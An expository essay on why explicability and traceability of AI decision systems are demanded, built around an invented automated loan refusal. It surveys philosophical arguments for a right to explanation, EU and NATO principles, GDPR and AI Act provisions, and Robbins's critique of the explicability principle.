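# Explicability and traceability in AI: why they are demanded and what they conflict with

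## What do explicability and traceability ask for, and when do values conflict?

Ethicists, public bodies and armed forces demand explicability and traceability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that make or help make decisions about people. Explicability means that people can find out how a system works and that someone is accountable for it. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back, through records, to the data, model version, design choices and people that produced it. Both demands have wide support, but they can conflict with other values. An explanation can expose a trade secret or help a fraudster, and detailed records can compromise the privacy of the people who appear in them.

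### A refused loan

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A woman asks a bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank's software passes her details to a model, which returns a 23 per cent probability that she will default. The bank lends only when this probability is below 15 per cent, so she gets a refusal within seconds. No employee looks at her file. She is the decision subject, the person whom the automated decision concerns.

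The bank will probably have got its model by supervised learning, which Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe with loans among their examples. The bank gathers its past loans. For each borrower *i* it has a set of facts $x_i$ (debt history, occupation and so on) and an outcome $y_i$, repaid or defaulted. Its data scientists pick a family of possible prediction rules, $H$, and a training program then searches that family for the rule $h$ with the smallest total error on the past loans:

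$$\min_{h \in H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} l(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss function $l$ measures how far each prediction fell from what the borrower did. People have to decide which past loans to include, which family of rules to search, which loss function to use, and whether to minimise the average error, because the formula doesn't determine these choices. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an example, based on synthetic data, of how these decisions matter. The usual method of minimising average error gave a rule that was right for 97 per cent of a majority group and 58 per cent of a minority. Training for the worst-served group instead gave 83 and 82 per cent. An applicant from the minority could receive a correct account of how her debts and income led to her score without learning about the choice of training method. To discover it, somebody would have to trace the score back to the people who built the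 model.

An explanation here is an account, given to a particular person, of why the system produced a particular output. The applicant, the bank's engineers and a financial regulator may each need a different one. For the applicant, the most useful form is often a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the input would have changed the decision, for example that she would have had the loan if her monthly debt payments had been below a third of her income. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output. A letter that attributes the refusal to her "short credit history" may sound sensible, but it is unfaithful if the length of her history did not affect the score.

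### Why people cannot tell

A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it gave its output. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which examines machine learning in settings such as credit scoring and spam filtering, traces opacity to three causes, and the applicant could face all of them at once. The bank may keep the model secret to protect it from competitors or from people who would game it. She may lack the training to read it, in which case publishing the code would not help her. Or the model may be so large, and combine inputs in a way so unlike human reasoning, that even the bank's engineers cannot say why it gave her 23 per cent and her neighbour 12.

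The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A court order can end secrecy, and an adviser can make up for a lack of expertise. Neither helps much with complexity, for which the bank has two broad options. It can build a simpler model, or keep the complicated one and add something that explains it.

The simpler option is an interpretable model, one whose actual workings a person can follow. Suppose the bank had used a short scoring table and lent to anyone with 60 points:

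| Feature | Points available | The applicant's points |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment in two years | 30 | 30 |
| Debt payments below a third of income | 25 | 0 |
| Two years or more in the same job | 20 | 20 |
| Savings account with the bank | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 50 |

The applicant can check the sum. She can also see that reducing her debt payments would bring her to 75 points and that opening a savings account would bring her to 65. Both counterfactual explanations are true but amount to very different advice, so even with a model this simple, someone at the bank has to choose what goes in the letter.

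Now suppose that the bank's real model adds up the outputs of 800 decision trees, too many for a person to follow. The bank can still produce a post hoc explanation, using a separate method after the model has produced its score. A common method is to vary the applicant's details slightly, run the model again many times, and report which changes moved the score most. The applicant may get a letter that looks just like the one she would have got from the scoring table. But the scoring table is the decision procedure itself, while the post hoc explanation comes from a second calculation about the model, so its faithfulness to the model needs to be tested.

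*The Ethics of Algorithms*, a review by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues of research from late 2016 to early 2020, adds three causes of opacity to Burrell's: badly structured code, a lack of tools for tracking large volumes of code and data, and constant updates. Developers can reprogram a deployed system continuously and from many places, which lets them fix faults but also lets them obscure the history of its development. This opacity is partly a failure of record-keeping, which no explanation method will repair. The review also cites the business ethicist Kirsten Martin's warning against building complex, hard-to-explain systems as a way to escape responsibility.

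### One demand met without the other

Suppose the bank keeps excellent records. It can show the provenance of its training data, meaning the recorded origin and history of each part. It also has an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the system and its operators did, kept so that others can check it later. From these records an inspector can learn that model version 4.2 scored the application on a Tuesday morning at 10.14, which inputs it received, who had approved that version and who had set the 15 per cent limit. The inspector can also run the same inputs through the same version and get 23 per cent again. But although the bank has logged the decision in full, it still cannot explain why the model gave 23 per cent.

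A decision can also be explained but not fully traced. Suppose a smaller lender uses the scoring table and sends the applicant a clear and faithful letter about her debts. She then asks who decided that debt payments should count for 25 points, and on what evidence. The lender can't tell her, because the table came from a consultant some years ago, the spreadsheet behind it is gone, and nobody wrote down who approved it.

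These cases also show that the two parts of explicability, intelligibility and accountability, relate differently to traceability. A model can be intelligible without records, as the small lender's case shows. Accountability usually requires records, because finding out who answers for a model takes a trail that leads to a person, although naming someone in a log does not by itself make them answer for anything.

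### Where the vocabulary comes from

The academic vocabulary draws heavily on *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2016), a survey that Tsamados and colleagues later updated. It sorts ethical concerns about algorithms into six types, which the refused loan can illustrate. Three concern the quality of the evidence. The evidence is *inconclusive* if the model has found that people resembling the applicant often default, because this correlation doesn't prove that she will. It is *inscrutable* if nobody can see how the data led to the score, and *misguided* if the data were bad to begin with, for instance because a credit file contains another person's debt. Two more types concern effects. *Unfair outcomes* arise if refusals fall too heavily on one group, and *transformative effects* arise if scoring changes how people see and arrange their lives, for instance by teaching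 them to manage their finances to improve their score.

The sixth concern, traceability, applies to all the others. Many people are involved in a system's data, design and use, so when something goes wrong it is hard to trace the cause and to say who is morally responsible. Tsamados and colleagues therefore class traceability as a question of both knowledge and ethics. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* adapts the same scheme and also uses "traceability" for the difficulty of assigning responsibility when people, organisations and machines have all contributed to a failure.

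Mittelstadt and colleagues noted that transparency can conflict with the privacy of data subjects and the autonomy of organisations. If the bank fully disclosed how its model scored the applicant, it might have to reveal the records of earlier borrowers from which the model learned. A bank that must publish every detail of its credit policy also loses some of its freedom to run its business.

In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed, brought this vocabulary into policy with its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group named four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. (The earlier AI4People project had argued for adding explicability to the principles of medical ethics.) When it turned the principles into practical requirements, the group divided transparency into traceability, explainability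 and communication. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, restates this passage. In its account, traceability means documenting the data gathering, the labelling, the algorithms and the decisions "to the best possible standard", so that people can find out why a decision was wrong and avoid repeating the mistake. Explainability covers both the technical process and the related human decisions, such as why the organisation deployed the system, and the explanation should suit the recipient's expertise. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine and what it can and cannot do.

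The terms overlap more than this division suggests. Under explainability, the expert group asks that people be able to understand *and trace* a system's decisions, and it says traceability helps with explainability. It also says that when nobody can explain why a model produced an output, other measures may be necessary as a fallback, including traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. This is sensible, but it substitutes one good for another. With complete records, an auditor might discover that the applicant's file contains a stranger's debt, and the bank could correct the error. But if the file is correct, the applicant can't learn from the records what she would have to change to get the loan.

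NATO went further in combining the two ideas. The third of the six principles in its 2021 AI strategy is "Explainability and Traceability", and it has a single definition: AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures, with verification and validation at NATO or national level. The definition does not explain either term separately or explicitly require a log, so it is unclear whether a system that its operators understand but nobody has documented would meet the principle. NATO puts clear human responsibility under a different principle, "Responsibility and Accountability", whereas the EU group includes it in explicability. NATO's revised AI strategy restates the six principles under the same names.

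### What counts as a conflict

A value conflict here means a situation in which doing more for one value means doing less for another, and there are real reasons to pursue both. According to engineers who study design choices, there must be a choice between at least two options, with at least two values relevant to it. The values must favour different options, and neither may trump the other. One value trumps another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, when any amount of the first, no matter how small, is worth more than any amount of the second.

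Suppose for now that the bank's 800 trees predict default better than its scoring table. Accuracy then favours the trees and intelligibility favours the table. If intelligibility always took priority, the bank would use the table, even if that meant more bad loans and more wrongly refused applicants. The AI committee of the UK House of Lords came close to this position when it declared it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, objected that such a rule hides a choice between values. Some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors do but cannot necessarily supply that sort of explanation, and patients might well prefer the better diagnosis. This is a good objection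 to an absolute rule, but it doesn't settle where the balance should lie for a loan, where a wrong answer is rarely fatal and the applicant has a strong interest in knowing what to do next.

Some disputes that look like conflicts between values are really disagreements between people about a single value. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes the two, using privacy as an example. Privacy can mean secrecy, control over who gets one's information and for what purpose, or respect for the norms of the setting in which one shared it. Suppose the bank proposes to keep every application for ten years so that auditors can trace old decisions. How far this conflicts with privacy depends on which conception the parties hold. The proposal is in tension with data minimisation, the data protection rule that an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose,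 and on the secrecy view the bank should hold as little as it can and delete it early. On the control view, the bank must keep *some* records, since it has to know what each applicant agreed to. On the third view, it may be proper for an auditor to read the file but seriously wrong for the marketing department to do so.

Other conflicts are real but temporary. Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict moral trade-offs, where getting more of one value always means giving up some of another, from tensions that arise from current technology or social arrangements. They think many of the tensions in AI are of the second kind, and they point out that the apparent trade-off between performance and interpretability has prompted research to reduce it. A similar conflict arose in Dutch flood protection. After the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the government planned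 to dam the Eastern Scheldt estuary, which would have protected the land but ruined the tidal habitat. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would close only when a flood threatened, preserving most of both the flood protection and the habitat.

When manufacturers had to replace the ozone-destroying coolant in household refrigerators in the 1990s, they wanted a compound that would break down quickly in the atmosphere and would not burn. Within a family of compounds built on one hydrocarbon, those with more hydrogen atoms break down faster but are also more flammable. Manufacturers could not avoid this trade-off within the family. Whether a conflict is strict therefore depends on how wide a range of options is allowed, and anyone who calls a trade-off unavoidable should say which options they considered.

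The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* presents the strongest form of the hopeful view, that conflicts arise only between the practices in which people embed values, and that those practices can change. This is excellent advice for designers but doubtful as a general truth. Suppose the applicant had applied jointly with her husband, and the bank refused them because of debts he had never mentioned to her. A faithful explanation would reveal those debts, and better software would not let the bank both tell her the reason and keep his debts private. The bank could change its practice and require joint applicants to agree beforehand that each may see the other's debts, but couples who would not agree could then not apply together, so someone would still lose out, though earlier and less visibly.

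Canca (2020), in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, argues that published lists of AI principles muddle final values, which matter for their own sake, with the means to them. For Canca, the core principles are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, and justice. Explainability, transparency, accountability and even privacy are instruments that protect those principles, and one instrument can be substituted for another. A risk-scoring tool for bail and parole needs to be explainable because judges and defendants have to engage with it. Software that optimises a car's energy use does not need to be, provided that developers test it thoroughly and drivers get the safety information they need. Canca concludes that there is "no deep ethical dilemma" if explainability does not suit a case. Deep dilemmas arise when core principles conflict, as with a system for diagnosing a dangerous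 contagious disease. Its developers need personal data that they cannot fully anonymise, waiting for everyone's consent would lead to deaths, and going ahead without consent would violate people's autonomy.

Tsamados and colleagues take a similar view of transparency. Following earlier work by Luciano Floridi and Matteo Turilli, they treat it as a condition that helps or hinders ethical practices, not as an ethical principle in itself. The distinction is useful, but it settles less than Canca suggests, because a means can be replaced only if something else serves the same purpose. An explanation may help the refused applicant discover that the bank discriminates, but statistical tests on thousands of decisions could also reveal this, perhaps more reliably. An explanation also helps her decide whether to pay down her debts, contest the decision or try another lender, which tests of the model's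 average behaviour cannot do. If the bank withholds the explanation to protect its trade secrets, she loses some of her autonomy unless it gives her something else she can act on. And anyone who believes that the bank owes her its reasons even when she could do nothing with them will deny that explanation is merely a means.

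## Why should people be owed an explanation of an automated decision?

Philosophers have offered several arguments that the bank owes somebody an explanation for refusing the applicant, but they disagree about who that is. Some think the bank should explain the decision to her, and others think it should answer to its own staff, a regulator or the public. They also disagree about what the explanation should contain and whether it should come before or after the refusal.

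### Explanation as a means to other principles

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) arrived at explicability by comparing six statements of AI ethics, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and the House of Lords committee's proposed code. It compared their 47 principles with the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. All six statements also included a demand that the four principles did not cover, under names such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". The paper added explicability as a fifth principle to cover this demand.

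The argument for explicability is that the other four principles depend on it. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it does. Autonomy here means choosing whether to hand a decision to a machine, and people cannot choose sensibly unless they know how the machine would act in their place. Justice requires that someone answer for a bad outcome, which takes some understanding of why it happened. If we must follow the four principles and cannot do so without explicability, then explicability is an obligation too.

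In the case of the refused loan, different people need to know different things. A regulator needs to know whether the model harms borrowers. The bank's directors needed to know how the software would behave before they let it refuse people without an employee's review. If the applicant's file contains a stranger's debt, somebody has to find the error and correct it.

The regulator's case is the weakest of these, because statistics can reveal much of the harm, just as they can reveal discrimination. The argument is stronger for justice, since no count of refusals would reveal the stranger's debt in this particular file. The agreement among the six documents adds little support. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) restates the argument but acknowledges that all six came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and that the framework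 would benefit from other perspectives. Critics also dispute whether explicability should count as a fifth principle if it serves the other four.

### Planning ahead and contesting mistakes

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and the city used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The fired teachers could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses cases like this to argue that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". By this Vredenburgh means being able to put one's interests to decision-makers, to plan around their rules, and to hold them to account for errors and unfairness. The argument runs as follows:

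1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they cannot reasonably avoid an institution that has power over important parts of their lives.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can give explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

The institutions may be private. A bank qualifies if people need credit to carry out their plans, and its duties grow where credit matters more, for instance where poorer people need loans to pay for education.

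Vredenburgh asks for two sorts of explanation. A *normative* explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which the applicant needs if she wants to object. A *causal* explanation tells her what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards, which she needs if she wants to plan. A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, might tell her that opening a savings account would have got her the loan under the scoring table. But if such accounts are merely common among people who repay, opening one won't make her better at repaying. A causal explanation would point her to her debt payments. With causal explanations, the bank also has less reason to fear that people will game the table, because those who follow the advice become better borrowers.

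Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that giving people evidence that something may be wrong isn't enough. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people don't have a lawyer in the family, and wouldn't know from the score alone what the employer was measuring or why it thought this was relevant.

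The most serious objection Vredenburgh considers concerns the burden of providing explanations. A simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, while an accurate one may be too complicated for her to use. The bank could tailor an explanation to each person, but it would have to collect more data and document every detail. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe only a high-level description of their rules and free access to experts who can help people use it, as caseworkers do for welfare claimants. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an algorithm spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and then accused many seasonal workers of claiming too much in weeks when they earned little. Once campaigners had publicised this general method, people could contest their debts without a detailed account of their own case.

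The answer works when a system's rule fits in a sentence, but the bank's 800 trees have no such rule. "We lend below a 15 per cent risk of default" is true, but the applicant can't plan with it, and a simplified version of the model may be wrong about her. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems will be hard to summarise accurately, and would then decide what is required by looking at the stakes. If a decision imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to satisfy the rules, the institution must not use the opaque system. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough. Vredenburgh notes that US law treats credit like an entitlement, requiring lenders to give the "principal reasons" for every adverse decision.

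Taylor (2023) objects in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source as a rational being, which an automated system isn't. It would be like asking a cloud why it rained. This is true of the model's 800 trees, but the applicant can put her question to the bank, whose managers had reasons for choosing the model and the limit. Those reasons may be thin, though. If she asks why a certain combination of facts counts against her, the managers may be able to say only that it predicted default in the past.

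Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of the right because they think an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want from it. A reviewer who can reverse the refusal might indeed help the applicant more than a letter explaining it. Vredenburgh had already conceded that an explanation achieves little without an appeals process. But the applicant has reason to want both, because an appeals process is of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

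### Trust, and whether it is warranted

When the applicant applied, she ticked a box agreeing to the bank's use of her data. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that her consent could not have been complete at that moment. A surgeon can describe a simple operation fairly fully in advance. A company that uses machine learning often cannot say which data will turn out to matter, what the system will infer from them or how else it will use them later. She therefore had to agree partly on trust, and by asking for her consent the bank invited that trust. Their argument is:

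1. Consent to algorithmic processing, especially to unpredictable later uses of data, is incomplete without an assurance of trust.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is unique in helping to give that assurance.
3. So a right to an explanation after the event is unique in helping to complete consent.

They derive two rights from this. Someone the company has harmed or wronged may demand a *remedial* explanation of what happened and why. One of their examples is a married couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband's credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Without an explanation, she could not tell what the company should put right or who should do it. The second right, to an *updating* explanation, doesn't depend on harm. Trust should change with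 the evidence, so people whose data a company holds may ask from time to time what it has done with them. This would cover the earlier borrowers whose records trained the bank's model, as well as the applicant.

Kim and Routledge show what a remedial explanation could contain using a linear model, which gives applicant $i$ a score by adding up her characteristics $x_{i,k}$, each multiplied by a weight $\beta_k$:

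$$s_i = \beta_0 x_{i,0} + \beta_1 x_{i,1} + \dots + \beta_K x_{i,K}$$

A generic explanation lists the characteristics with the largest positive and negative weights, while a specific one lists those with the largest products $\beta_k x_{i,k}$, which depend on the applicant's own details. Kim and Routledge suggest that a very short credit history could be an important factor even if its weight is moderate. This works only if the bank measures the history against a sensible baseline. Suppose each year of history is worth 2 points and she has half a year. The product is 1 point, too small to mention. Measured against an average borrower with 12 years, it is $2 \times (0.5 - 12) = -23$ points, which may be the main reason for the refusal. So even with a linear model, someone has to decide whom to compare her with. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that many modern models are far from linear and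 much harder to interpret.

Kim and Routledge's argument for a right to an explanation is stronger for later uses of data than for the refusal of a loan. They accept that the right loses much of its basis wherever a company may properly act without consent, and a bank can hardly let applicants opt out of a check on whether they can repay. Explanations are also probably not the only way to show that a company deserves trust. An independent audit might assure the applicant just as well, and Kim and Routledge themselves call the readiness to explain "perhaps not exhaustive" as a sign of trustworthiness.

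They also consider whether people can reasonably trust companies that make money by tracking them and selling their data. They reply that explanations won't solve this problem but will help people see it and adjust their trust. The reply is sound, and it means that a good explanation may make people trust a company less.

Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that a company has no moral duty simply to raise its customers' trust, so the aim should be warranted trust. Cheon treats explicability as a *prima facie* duty, one that holds unless stronger reasons outweigh it, and applies it to systems that assess people in ways that matter morally. Accuracy may outweigh this duty in medical diagnosis, for example, and speed may outweigh it in an emergency.

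Cheon gives two arguments for the duty to explain. The first concerns the people a system assesses, whose trust is warranted only if the system, including those who build and run it, is competent and responds to their interests. For a decision such as a loan, competence includes fairness, and nobody can check for fairness while the grounds of the decision are hidden. The second argument concerns the people who use the system. A loan officer who has to answer for a decision must be able to accept, change or reject the model's recommendation, and can't do so intelligently without knowing what the model can do and where it fails.

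Alex London, a bioethicist, objects that reliability matters more than explanation. People sensibly take pills that have proved safe and effective even if nobody knows how they work. Cheon replies that a good record isn't enough where due process matters, as it does when an institution judges a person. This reply shows that somebody must be able to examine the grounds of the bank's decisions, but not that the applicant must be the one. She trusts her pills because a regulator has examined them, and she could trust a lending model in the same way. Robbins, another critic, would give explanations only to the people who use the system, since applicants can rarely judge whether a ground for refusal is a good one. Cheon answers that an explanation can be necessary without being sufficient.

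The second argument does not fit the refused loan well, because no loan officer made the decision. It applies instead to the managers who adopted the model and set the limit. If the bank appointed an employee to review refusals, the argument would apply to that employee too. Without some explanation of the 23 per cent, the employee could do little more than pass the figure on.

### Power and the public

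In all but the first of these arguments, the main claim to an explanation belongs to the applicant or the bank's staff. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that it belongs to the political community. On Lazar's account, people may exercise governing power, the power to set, apply and enforce the norms by which an institution works, only if they have the right to and follow proper procedures. Lazar argues that they meet these standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out that they do. The community cannot find this out unless those in power can explain their decisions, so those in power have a duty to be able to explain them.

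Lazar argues that power can be illegitimate just because people can't check it. In his example, a town appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. The draw took place and the constable may be sincere, but nobody can establish that the order has any authority behind it. In Lazar's view, the town has tried to give the constables authority and failed. He similarly argues that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals do not have equal standing.

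The explanation that Lazar wants does not require anyone to understand the inner workings of a model. It should show:

- which rules the system applied, and whether the institution was entitled to apply them;
- what data the model learned from, and whether they were proper evidence;
- whether the system treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse a decision;
- which people were responsible, with an audit trail that leads from the decision back to whoever authorised them to make it.

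The last item makes traceability part of the explanation. The duty mostly applies to whole systems. Those in power must be able to give an explanation when the community asks, but they don't have to write to everyone they refuse.

Patients may not care about an explanation if the unexplained diagnosis is more accurate, but Lazar argues that medicine has three features that other uses of power often lack: researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank's interests also differ from those of applicants, because it loses money on a bad loan while they bear most of the harm from a wrong refusal.

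Explanations may also help people game a system. Lazar's view has an advantage here, because the community's representatives can receive the explanation in confidence. Lazar gives the example of an army, which owes an explanation of its AI use to the elected representatives who oversee it, but not to its enemies.

It is less clear that a bank governs anybody when it turns down a loan. Lazar includes lending decisions among the uses of AI that give some people power over others, but the clearest examples of governing are public agencies, courts and the platforms that police online speech. His thesis is that an institution owes the public an explanation if it uses AI to govern, and one bank among fifty probably doesn't govern. If all fifty bought their scores from the same company, that company would in effect set the terms of borrowing for the whole country, and the argument would be much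 stronger. In Lazar's view, customers' consent would not release the company from the duty, because consent counts for little when people have no reasonable alternative. But the company could satisfy the duty with a confidential report to a parliamentary committee, and the applicant would learn nothing about her own case. For that she would need Vredenburgh's individual right to an explanation, which Lazar regards as a complement to the democratic duty.

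### One refusal, several explanations

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) offers a way to distinguish these demands. It defines moral transparency as a relation between a thing, an audience and a purpose. A thing is morally transparent to an audience when they can get relevant, understandable information about it, enough to explain how it supports or conflicts with the values at stake. A loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the reason in everyday language. A campaign group that wants to check a credit-scoring system for discrimination needs information about its training data and design, and a comparison of scores across groups.

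One argument for explaining automated decisions starts from responsibility. People who build or use a tool must answer for what it has done and take care over what it will do, and they cannot do either without knowing enough about it. Respect for the people their decisions affect also requires them to be honest about how those decisions came about. So they must make the relevant information available to those people and to others with a proper role, such as auditors and journalists.

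The weak point is the word "enough", because the bank holds the information and has an interest in concluding that very little will do. Hayes and colleagues allow that an algorithm needn't be explainable if its users can otherwise show that it does no harm, and that an institution may confine sensitive details to a trusted auditor. To prevent abuse, they ask institutions to document and justify whatever they withhold, and want at least one agency with real powers to have access to it. This is a reasonable answer if such an agency exists, but otherwise the bank would decide for itself whether it had disclosed enough.

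Applied to the refused loan, the arguments call for these explanations:

| Argument | Who should receive it | What it should contain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving other principles (Floridi and colleagues) | Directors, regulators, people harmed | What the system does, how it would decide, who answers for it | Before the bank delegates decisions; after harm |
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The applicant, with expert help | The rule, the reasons for it, what helps people repay | Before she applies; after a refusal |
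| Trust (Kim and Routledge) | The applicant and earlier borrowers | What counted most in her score; later uses of their data | After harm; otherwise on request |
| Legitimacy (Lazar) | The public or its representatives | Rules, evidence, consistency, chain of authority | Whenever they ask |
| Warranted trust and autonomy (Cheon) | The applicant; the model's users | Grounds of the decision; strengths and limits of the model | After the decision; before users rely on the model |
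| Moral transparency (Hayes and colleagues) | Anyone affected or with a proper role | Enough to judge the effect on a given value | From design to use |

A letter about her debt payments would give the applicant much of what Vredenburgh asks for on her behalf, but the public would learn nothing from it about how the bank treats different groups. A confidential file for the regulator would cover the treatment of groups but would not explain the decision to the applicant. The letter could also help people game the model, while a leak of the file would expose far more of the bank's secrets.

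### What European law grants

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives the applicant two relevant rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may take such a decision if a contract with that person requires it, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to know that such decision-making exists and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them.

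Neither article uses the word "explanation". It appears only in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one, a debate Kim and Routledge describe. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi held that the GDPR gave people only a general description of the system in advance. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought a more flexible reading included an explanation after the decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely took the second view in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which entitles people to an explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach a result. Since no employee looked at the applicant's file, she can now rely on this right.

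If a loan officer had made the decision with the model's help, the applicant's position under the GDPR would have been weaker, because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for such cases. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including checks on individuals' creditworthiness. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it would add little to the applicant's claim after a fully automated refusal.

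The start date of Article 86 has become uncertain. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The Commission drafted the delay for the parts of Chapter III that define high-risk systems and set out the duties of their suppliers and users. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation has existed since August 2026. A bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the rules that classify it apply. In that case, a borrower whom a loan officer refused on a model's advice would have to wait until December 2027 to use the right.

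## Does AI ethics need a principle of explicability?

The bank may owe the applicant an explanation even if AI ethics needs no general principle of explicability. Lending rules might be enough to establish that duty, or the older principles of medical ethics might already include it. Most critics of the principle accept that some decisions call for an explanation, but they disagree with its supporters about where the duty comes from and how much it covers.

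### The decision or the machine

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) says the principle of explicability is meant to give people meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Someone who knows why a model produced an output can accept, challenge or overrule it. This requires an explanation that names the considerations behind the output. Robbins's daughter could explain hitting her brother by saying that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity, but her parent wants to hear that he had taken her favourite stuffed animal. Similarly, a technical account of how a network turns inputs into outputs would not tell a reviewer at a bank whether an applicant's race had counted against her.

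Robbins then objects that the principle demands explicability of AI systems when only harmful acts need explaining. When the same daughter suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, nobody minds, because dancing hurts no one. It would be silly to require that children in general be explicable. Many versions of the principle do apply only to decisions that significantly affect people. Floridi and colleagues, for instance, ask for more explicability in AI systems that make "socially significant decisions". Robbins thinks this restriction concedes his point, because a list of decisions that need explaining applies to whoever makes them, so the principle is no longer about AI. For example, the bank would owe the applicant its reasons even if a loan officer had refused her using pencil and paper.

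This seems right about the source of the duty. But a principle about AI may still be useful, because a new technology can make an old duty much harder to fulfil. For example, building codes have special rules for electrical wiring, although the duty not to burn down a neighbour's house doesn't depend on electricity.

Robbins also argues that a general principle would deprive us of the benefits of harmless systems. If a fraud detection model blocks a credit card, the customer can confirm the purchase and use the card again, so all that matters is how well the model performs. Robbins also reports that a program for detecting cardiac arrest during emergency calls was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. Banning the program because its decisions could not be explained would lead to avoidable deaths.

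The emergency program is a good example of a system to judge by its results, but Robbins goes too far in saying it cannot cause harm. Operators may come to treat its silence as proof that nothing is wrong, a worry Robbins reports in a footnote. Another of Robbins's examples, a model that classifies moles as cancerous or harmless, has the same problem. Robbins says the consequence is simply a biopsy, which is true for moles the model flags, but a patient whose melanoma it labels harmless may go home without one. Both systems carry serious risks, and careful testing protects people from those risks better than explanations would.

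Robbins acknowledges that few supporters of the principle want every program to be explicable. The EU's expert group wrote that the need for explicability depends heavily on the context and on how serious a wrong output would be. The objection about harmless systems therefore applies mainly to carelessly worded principles.

### The catch

Robbins's most original argument says that explanations and machine learning are never useful together:

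1. If a decision needs an explanation, we may leave it to machine learning only if the system reports the considerations behind its output and a person can check that they are acceptable.
2. A person can check this only by already knowing which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this can write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program.
4. So wherever an explanation would do its job, machine learning is unnecessary.

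Robbins illustrates this with loan decisions. Suppose the explanation for refusing an applicant is that he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A reviewer would reject the decision. If the explanation for accepting another applicant is that she has little debt compared with her savings and a high income compared with her rent, the reviewer would be satisfied, but only because the bank already knew that these ratios matter. The bank could have programmed them directly and left out height and race.

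Robbins's conclusion is stricter than most versions of the principle he attacks. Refusing a loan is a decision that needs an explanation, so the bank should use rules that people have written instead of its 800-tree model, however good explanation methods become.

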